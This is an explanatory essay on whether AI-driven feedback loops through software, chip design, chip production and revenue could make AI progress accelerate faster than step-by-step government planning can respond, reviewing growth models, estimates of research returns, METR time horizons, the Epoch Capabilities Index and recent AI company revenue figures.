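# Feedback loops in AI progress and the limits of step-by-step planning

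## The argument and the terms it uses

A feedback loop in AI progress occurs when one improvement in artificial intelligence leads to another. AI systems write code and run experiments for the companies that build their successors. They also earn revenue that pays for more computing power, and they give rival companies and states a reason to hurry. Some researchers and forecasters argue that these effects will make progress accelerate, and that governments and companies that plan one step at a time will then act too late.

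Suppose, for example, that a government studies a risk from AI for one year, legislates in the second and enforces the law in the third. Had it begun in March 2023, when the American company OpenAI released its model GPT-4, legislators would still have been at work in December 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning model" (a type that works through a problem at length before answering). Enforcement would have started in March 2025. Over the following year, according to the release dates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI released GPT-5 and its competitor Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Officials would have been applying a law based on a study of GPT-4 to these newer models.

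### The argument in numbered form

The general argument behind this example has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI speeds up AI research, so better AI arrives sooner.
2. This loop and others, which run through chips, money and competition, reinforce one another.
3. New capability becomes real-world change quickly.
4. Nobody can forecast the timing well.
5. Therefore plans made of successive steps fail, because the situation changes before the later steps begin.

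*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the Oxford research institute Forethought, gives the fullest version of the argument. Its central claim is that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. People would then have to make hard-to-reverse decisions, such as those about new weapons, "on a timescale far shorter than what human institutions are designed for".

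Forethought illustrates faster progress by imagining the history of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Kennedy would think no faster than before, and the argument depends on this difference in speed. If institutions sped up along with technology, the same events would just happen sooner. Forethought therefore describes a second scenario, in which technology keeps its historical pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

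People who follow AI closely accept or reject each premise separately. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes two camps. One expects AI to improve its own algorithms so effectively that an explosion in capability takes three to twelve months. The other expects that loop to play a minimal part, and chips and robots to speed up change gradually over five to twenty years. The slower camp accepts most of premise 2 but discounts premise 1.

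Some people also doubt Premise 3, because AI might become extremely capable in mathematics and coding while the rest of the economy carries on as before. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) calls AI's real-world capabilities impressive. But he argues, based on data about AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that these capabilities fall far short of what influential forecasts and benchmarks suggest.

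The conclusion could be true even if not all four premises are. Fast, steady progress can outpace a slow plan without accelerating, as in the example of the three-year law above. The conclusion could also be false even if all four premises were true, if institutions learned to decide much faster or if the steps of a plan did not have to wait for one another. Forethought acknowledges that superintelligent AI advisers might help significantly with decisions, but expects human brains and institutional schedules to remain a bottleneck.

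### I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine

Premise 1 goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could set a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). That paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Most of the rest is about how to build one, and includes a theory of how assemblies of brain cells might represent meaning.

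Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

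Good's deduction is sound up to the claim that the machine could design a better one. He has not justified the word "unquestionably", because he does not show how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to design. If every improvement required far more work than the one before, the machines could keep improving, but more and more slowly. People who make the argument today try to fill this gap by estimating how much progress additional research effort produces. They also start at an earlier stage than Good did, with AI systems that help human researchers but cannot yet replace them.

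Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. His error doesn't count against the mechanism he described. It is early evidence for premise 4, though, because it shows that a person can describe a loop clearly and still badly misjudge when it will start. He was more cautious about the later machines, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

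Two terms come from this argument. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with humans doing a shrinking share of the work. An intelligence explosion is a period in which automated AI research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Unlike Good's definition, this one specifies a speed, so recursive self-improvement can happen too slowly to count as an intelligence explosion.

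### Loops, delays and decision horizons

In an AI feedback loop, AI does work that improves AI, and the improved AI then does that work better. Each cycle takes time. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the main delay when AI improves software is training a new model, which takes about three months. Improvements in chip design take many months to pass through the factories, and new chip factories take years to build. A loop can also be weak, in which case automation speeds up AI progress at first, but the pace may then fall back.

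Sequential planning means setting the order of steps in advance, then finishing and learning from each step before starting the next. A government plans sequentially when it studies a problem, then passes a law, then enforces it. There are good reasons to work this way, since the study may show that a law is unnecessary or that the obvious law would do harm.

Decision delay is the time from first seeing a need to having a response in force. For the three-year plan, it is two years if the government starts its study the day it notices the risk, and longer if it waits. Decision horizon is how far ahead someone can plan before the plan's assumptions are likely to be out of date.

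In these terms, the argument is a comparison of two lengths of time, the decision horizon and the decision delay. Premises 1 to 4 are reasons to think that the horizon is shrinking. The conclusion follows where the horizon becomes shorter than the delay, so a plan with a delay of only a few weeks may still work after changes that would make a plan for a statute fail.

### Steady growth and acceleration

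In this argument, "acceleration" means a rise in the growth rate itself, which is stricter than the everyday use of the word for almost any rapid growth. The test is whether the doubling time, the time a measured quantity takes to double, gets shorter. Under steady exponential growth, it stays constant. The invented numbers below show a quantity growing in each way.

| Level reached | Steady exponential growth | Accelerating growth |
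|---|---|---|
| 1 | month 0 | month 0 |
| 2 | month 6 | month 6 |
| 4 | month 12 | month 11 |
| 8 | month 18 | month 15 |
| 16 | month 24 | month 18 |
| 32 | month 30 | month 20 |

The steady series doubles every six months. Its growth rate never changes, but it can feel like acceleration to people living through it because the series gains one unit in the first six months and sixteen in the last six. In the accelerating series, successive doublings take six, five, four, three and two months. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, steady growth is a straight line and accelerating growth curves upwards.

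The two series are only a month apart for the first year, so an observer with imprecise measurements could not tell which one was happening. A doubling time can also drop once, for instance from six months to four, and then stay there. Growth then accelerates once and continues steadily at the higher rate, and the drop is not by itself a reason to expect another.

### Two meanings of compressed timelines

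"Compressed timelines" can mean that AI milestones will come earlier or that the gaps between them will be shorter. One can happen without the other. For example, forecasters might expect AI to take over programming in 2032, AI research in 2035 and most office work in 2040. If they revised those dates to 2028, 2031 and 2036, every milestone would come four years earlier, but the gaps would still be three and five years. Revising them instead to 2032, 2033 and 2034 would shorten each gap to one year without changing the date for programming.

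When milestones arrive earlier, a government has less time to prepare. Sequential planning depends on having time to learn from one milestone before the next, and shorter gaps between milestones reduce that time.

Kokotajlo (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats "AI timelines" and "takeoff speeds" as separate subjects. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* divides the idea of a fast takeoff further, separating how suddenly the transition to AI-driven research happens from how much progress speeds up. It compares how much a 1% increase in AI labour would add to AI progress with how much a 1% increase in human labour would add. The transition begins when the effect of AI labour exceeds a tenth of the human effect and ends when it exceeds nine tenths. Forethought thinks this could take anywhere from months to decades, and that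 the pace of progress could rise twofold or a hundredfold in that time. A sudden transition could therefore still bring only a modest speed-up.

### What the time horizon measures

Much of the debate about acceleration relies on two measures, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both are based on how AI systems perform on tests. They provide evidence of how fast capabilities improve, but they don't measure how fast those capabilities change the world, which is the subject of premise 3.

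The evaluation non-profit METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks as quickly as they can, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent, a model with software tools that let it act, then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

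A hypothetical model succeeds nearly always at five-minute tasks, half the time at two-hour tasks and almost never at two-day tasks. Its 50% time horizon is two hours. Its 80% time horizon is shorter, because the model reaches that reliability only on easier tasks.

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model takes. METR points out that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do whatever a professional does in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people METR times start with little context, as a new employee would. The 50% success rate is an average over uneven results. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

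The difficulty of multiplying a model's time horizon by a given factor depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A fall in the doubling time could partly reflect models passing through a range where difficulty hardly rises.

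METR also needs tasks that the best models fail. Without them, as Lee explains, the curve has no firm upper end and the estimate becomes very uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest revision in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The revision adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, a model designs an AI evaluation and METR's researchers judge the result.

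### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark is a standard set of test problems. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that a benchmark is useful for one to three years before the leading models score close to full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them in the June 2026 version. When the same models have been tested on two benchmarks, Epoch AI can work out which is harder, and a model earns a higher ECI by doing well on harder ones.

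The method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, all at once, from this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how sharply scores change around that point. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%.

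Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. A model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

Growth in the ECI therefore has no doubling time, and acceleration means that the best models gain more points per year than before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents detecting rapid accelerations as one of the index's uses. Epoch AI calculates the index from benchmark scores alone, with no assumptions about release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

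## When AI-assisted research makes progress accelerate

Whether premise 1 leads to acceleration depends on how much effort each improvement in a machine takes, which Good did not work out. When AI does research, every improvement in AI adds to the research workforce. But improvements become harder to find, because researchers usually make the easy ones first. Progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements.

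The simplest form of the loop involves only software, while the number of chips stays the same. Chips, money and rivalry can add other loops, but this one could be the quickest because developers can improve software without waiting for new factories.

### The growth equation

Economists often describe research with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it needs two quantities. Software efficiency, S, is how much capability a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. Research effort, R, is the amount of work going into better software. The model relates them like this:

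growth rate of S = R^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve software twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they improve it only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them repeat others' work. The exponent β (beta) accounts for new ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate that the same team can achieve halves each time S doubles.

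A team that never grows therefore makes slower and slower progress. To keep software improving at a constant rate, a company has to add researchers quickly enough for R^λ to grow as fast as S^β. When it does, the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of R equals λ/β. This ratio is r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

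Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in step with S. Putting S in the place of R gives:

growth rate of S = S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1, the growth rate rises as S rises, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, so the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

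*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the condition without algebra. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but because the workforce doubles each time, progress accelerates if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two and slows if it grows by more.

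### A worked example

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of S takes 12 months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That factor is about 1.35 when r is 0.7, exactly 1 when r is 1, and about 0.71 when r is 2.

| Doubling of S | Months at r = 0.7 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 16.2 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 21.7 | 12 | 6.0 |
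| Fourth | 29.3 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 39.4 | 12 | 3.0 |
| All five | about 119 | 60 | about 34 |

At r = 2, each doubling takes 0.707 times as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings takes a finite time of 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. In theory, software is a thousand times more efficient after 39.7 months, a million times more efficient about a day before the series ends, and infinitely efficient at the end.

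That cannot happen, and the equation produces it only because r stays at 2 forever. Eth and Davidson give two physical reasons why r must fall. Signals take time to travel through a chip, so software cannot improve faster than the hardware can implement the changes. A fixed stock of hardware can also run only a finite, though enormous, number of algorithms, and one of them must be the best. Once software reached that limit, r would be zero. In practice, then, progress follows an S-shaped curve, accelerating for a while before it slows and levels off.

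Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Eth and Davidson doubt that it lies just above the first AI systems able to replace human researchers. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years. Developers were already using nearly a hundred times as many to train the largest models, which suggests that training methods still had a lot of room to improve.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but duplicated work also lengthens the timetable, even when r stays the same. If λ were 0.5 rather than 1, with r still at 2, each doubling would take 84% as long as the last instead of 71%, and the series would end after about 75 months rather than 41.

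### Estimates of r

Because r also describes what human researchers achieve, people can estimate it before AI takes over the research. Eth and Davidson compare growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. For algorithms in general, the median gain in efficiency on large problems was 28% a year. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates, a rough measure of effort, grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4.

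Their other figures come from more careful statistical work by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Main weakness as evidence about AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Wide range, from 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Measures savings in data, not in computing power |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Rarely uses deep learning, the basis of current AI |
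| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs studied did not use deep learning |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Rarely use deep learning |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Very rough measure of effort |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these. But Epoch AI measured effort there by counting researchers who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, which leaves out changes in the average researcher's ability. It also measured how efficiently developers could train a system, whereas the loop depends on how many trained AI researchers a company can run. Eth and Davidson therefore have to assume that the efficiency of training systems and the efficiency of running them improve at similar rates.

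They then adjust the figures. Counting gains from better prompting, fine-tuning and software tools, as well as from better training, might double r. Efficiency data also miss new capabilities, and including those might double it again. These adjustments bring their best guess to between 1 and 4. But the data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth, so they lower the range to between about 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware.

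These adjustments affect the answer more than the data do. Halving the image-recognition figure of 1.4 for fixed hardware, without making either upward adjustment, gives an r of 0.7, so progress would slow down. With either upward adjustment, it would accelerate. Eth and Davidson present the size of the adjustments as a matter of judgement and acknowledge that the equation itself might describe AI research wrongly.

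They put the probability of a software-only intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can fully automate AI research, hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives a probability of about 50% for acceleration through software alone. It cites another estimate of r, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson worked on both estimates of r, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

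As researchers use up the easy ideas, r should fall, so the earlier AI takes over research, the more likely r is to still be above 1 at that point.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for the earlier period, when people still do much of the work. It defines an acceleration as self-sustaining if it continues without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training.

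Their loop has more links than the simple one. Research effort makes software more efficient, efficient software makes models more capable, and capable models add to research effort. For each link they use an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The acceleration sustains itself if the elasticities multiply to more than 1:

r × (response of capability to efficiency) × (response of research effort to capability) > 1

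Under full automation in the simple model, doubling efficiency doubles research effort, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and the condition is again r > 1. If models help with only part of the research, those terms multiply to less than 1 and r has to be higher.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have research staff and the computing power used for experiments. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and assume that a 15% gain in software efficiency adds about one point, as a 15% increase in training computing power has done.

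With r at 1, a 15% rise in research effort eventually brings a 15% rise in efficiency, which is worth one ECI point. The loop therefore sustains itself only if that extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

The best available figure is lower, at about 9% per ECI point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff surveyed about another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that it made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives the 9% figure. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

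Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People's work is also only one part of research, so making people four times as productive raises total research effort less than fourfold.

Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable given the data they chose, but changing one input could reverse it. Their 9% is an average over 16 points, while the condition depends on the gain from the latest point. If one of the two doublings in that fourfold gain had come with the last four points, the current figure would be 19% a point and the loop would have passed the threshold. The value of r is also uncertain. One estimate they list has software efficiency growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still tripled each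 year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% they calculate.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may fall back below it. Suppose training a model has two stages, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduces the computing power that stage needs to a hundredth, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other stage still needs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, such as making a model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

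Progress could also accelerate only in the abilities that AI research requires. Premise 1 would then be true but would give little support to premise 3.

### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

A developer can improve AI very quickly without having passed any of these thresholds. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why by following one small improvement through a single developer's research process. The improvement raises later research productivity by an amount a. Only a fraction of that gain, χ (chi), survives testing, training and release to reach the next model. Meanwhile, the advance has made further progress harder by an amount σ (sigma). Burtsev combines the three into a reproduction number:

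reproduction number = χ × a / σ

An epidemic grows when its reproduction number, the number of new cases each case causes, is above 1. The same threshold applies to AI-assisted research. For example, a small advance might raise research productivity by 30%, with half of that gain reaching the next model, while the next advance becomes 10% harder. The reproduction number is then 0.5 × 30 / 10 = 1.5, so the effects of the improvement grow with each cycle.

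The developer's basic rate of research doesn't appear in the formula. Hiring more people or buying more chips brings the gains sooner, but it also brings the harder problems sooner, and the two effects cancel out. A well-funded developer can therefore make rapid progress even if its reproduction number is below 1.

Eth and Davidson give an example of progress that is fast but slowing. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. In the worked example with r = 2, progress accelerates, but software only doubles in the first year.

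A self-amplifying loop can also start slowly. Its speed depends partly on how long an improvement takes to produce better research. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of a small improvement takes at least about ten months to double, however much research the developer does in each cycle. When the reproduction number is just above 1, growth is far slower, and an observer might mistake it for ordinary progress.

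Burtsev simulates several strengths of feedback. Without feedback, his model reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he represents as a fixed level of capability, after 24 years. Weak feedback that never passes the threshold shortens this to about 21 years. Very strong feedback shortens the gap between AGI and superintelligence from 72 years to less than six months. He chose these strengths to illustrate different outcomes, because there are no data yet on the real strengths. In every simulation that passes the threshold, research eventually becomes so hard that the reproduction number falls below 1 again. However, he notes that a scientific breakthrough could open up new ideas and restart the process.

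The steepness of a benchmark trend is therefore poor evidence of whether AI progress is amplifying itself. Burtsev argues that researchers should measure whether gains in AI's research ability are becoming more effective at producing further gains.

### Computing power for experiments

But AI systems doing research need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If extra researchers have to wait for the same chips, they may add little.

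If researchers and experiments contribute equally to R in the growth equation, doubling both doubles R, but doubling the researchers alone multiplies it by only 1.41. In that case, with a fixed supply of experiments, progress accelerates only if r is above 2, which is at the top of Eth and Davidson's range. If every researcher instead needs a set number of experiments, adding researchers achieves nothing once the chips are fully in use.

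Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power that experiments need. If doubling S also halves the computing power per experiment, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the condition returns to r > 1. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. A large AI workforce could design experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result was clear, or work on methods that need few chips, such as prompting.

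This reply works only if small experiments remain informative. If researchers can learn about the best models only by training others nearly as large, the experiments grow with the models and the savings disappear. There is some evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale. In a 2025 paper that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for the initial training of models improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Some of the best new algorithms may therefore help little if a developer's computing power has stopped growing.

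Cunningham and colleagues point out that causation could run the other way. Developers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected to have more chips each year. If the supply had been fixed, they might have looked for different ones. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computing power, but their results were inconclusive. The objection is a good reason to lower r, as Eth and Davidson do, but the evidence doesn't show whether r should fall below 1.

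### Steps that cannot run in parallel

Even with enough chips, some work has to wait for other work to finish. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of speeding up production at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and then test it, probably several times over.

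Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that at any given moment there is a limit to how fast a company can progress, however many researchers it adds. In the growth equation, by contrast, a low λ means that extra researchers help less, but a company could still reach any speed by adding enough of them. Trammell's limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools that let people or AI systems divide up work and combine the results. A good simulator of the factory would raise the limit, because engineers could test many changes at once. So would software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

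Progress after automation then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the usual condition on r still holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it rises just fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Past data on r cannot distinguish these cases, because human research teams have rarely grown fast enough to reach the ceiling.

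Trammell himself answers much of this objection. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results immediately. This could raise the ceiling a lot at once, though it wouldn't remove it. Each AI researcher could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding workers. He concludes that limits on parallel work won't necessarily prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion, and that hardly anyone has studied how strong these limits are. He suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and measuring how much more they achieve.

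Eth and Davidson consider whether the time it takes to train each new model would hold up the loop. They suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each takes 75% as long. But efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also be used to make models more capable, so r must be high enough to allow both. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but they accept that they could be wrong.

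### Friction between one model and the next

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that AI is becoming central to AI development but doubts that the gains will compound. He argues that recursive self-improvement requires a loop that keeps running without losing efficiency, and he expects losses to grow as companies apply more agents and computing power to a problem.

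Some of the losses arise because AI can automate only narrow work. An agent can reduce a model's error on a single test, but that doesn't always make the model more useful. The best researchers balance many goals at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, where improving one area can easily damage another. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about software that would design AI models automatically, but such software never changed how he worked.

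Other losses come from supervision. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people can direct 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, even unlimited help with the rest cannot make the whole job more than ten times faster. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, and managers will still argue over who gets the chips.

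Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect, but the prediction is hard to test because he doesn't say which measure he means. A steady gain in ECI points looks linear on a chart, but we would expect the same pattern if software efficiency were growing exponentially.

Burtsev does not discuss Lambert's essay, but his model suggests that a loop can lose much of each gain to friction and still amplify itself. Friction lowers χ, the fraction of each gain that reaches the next model. In the example with a reproduction number of 1.5, the developer already loses half of every gain and would have to lose more than two-thirds for the number to fall below 1. Eth and Davidson describe an effect that partly offsets the supervision problem. Once AI can do 95% of research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the other 5%, which receive about 20 times as much human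 effort.

This answers the claim that friction by itself rules out acceleration, but not the Interconnects essay's stronger claim that losses increase with scale. If χ keeps falling as companies add agents, a loop that starts above the threshold will eventually drop below it. Burtsev allows for this, since human review and the capacity to run experiments can both become overloaded as AI produces more work. Companies could check whether χ is falling by tracking how many AI-generated improvements reach the next model as they add agents.

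## How software, chips, money and competition reinforce one another

A company that automates its research can still use only the chips it has. If r is below 1, better software alone won't make progress accelerate. But AI can also help people design chips, build them and earn the money to pay for them. According to premise 2, these loops strengthen one another, so together they might cause an acceleration that none could cause alone.

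### Software, chip design and chip production

Forethought describes three loops in which AI improves the technology it runs on. In the first, the software loop, AI improves the methods for training its successors. The main delay is the training run, though fine-tuning a finished model or improving its tools takes much less time.

In the chip design loop, AI takes over the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them. Factories produce the improved chips, developers use them to train and run better AI, and that AI designs the next chips. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design immediately, but it needs many months to produce a large stock. Improvements to the machines that print patterns on chips take longer, because the Dutch company ASML must build the new machines and chip manufacturers must install them before production starts.

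In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials, build the factories and operate them. More chips lead to better AI, which designs better robots. This is the slowest of the three loops, and Forethought expects AI to automate it last, partly because robotics has progressed slowly.

The slower loops, hardware research and chip production, seem more likely than the software loop to accelerate once AI runs them. Each time companies have doubled their research effort on hardware, the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about five times. For software, Forethought estimates 1.2 doublings for each doubling of research effort. Expanding chip production needs hardly any new ideas, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots.

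| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | 50% | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip design | Many months | 65% | 75% | A further millionfold |
| Chip production | Years | 80% | 90% | A further hundred-thousandfold |

The last column refers to effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with software efficiency. Forethought calls all these numbers very rough. The percentages assume that AI does all the work in a loop and that neither regulation nor conflict interferes. The five doublings for hardware also reflect spending on laboratories and equipment, so AI that supplied only the thinking would achieve less.

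### Revenue that pays for computing power

The money loop can run without robots. A better model attracts customers and investors, and the developer spends their money on chips and data centres, then uses the extra computing power to build the next model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual companies. In a larger version of the loop, AI raises the output of the whole economy, and the extra output can pay for more computing power.

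Customers may start paying within weeks of a release, but new data centres take much longer to build. Investors shorten the wait by paying for them before the revenue arrives. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending from outside investment rather than revenue. The loop could therefore weaken if investors lost confidence, even while models kept improving.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
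|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | About $17 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | About 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss for the quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion |
| Run-rate revenue | About $81 billion (31 October) | About $50 billion (end of November) |

Run-rate revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year, so neither company's figure is an audited result. Anthropic gave its figure in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

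The figures for OpenAI are less reliable. The quarterly revenue figure comes from one unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and the loss figure comes from another unnamed source cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The run rate is a press figure from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources for a figure of nearly $70 billion, which the later reports do not support.

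The two columns are not strictly comparable either. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of those sales, according to iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

Both companies are growing very fast, but the figures don't show steady acceleration. Anthropic's revenue had risen by 144% in the previous quarter, so its doubling time lengthened from a little over two months to more than five. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the filing warns of a possible sharp slowdown. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its annualised revenue grew by 70% in the third quarter (*Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman*, Exame, 2026). But by the end of November, the reported run rate had not changed for two months.

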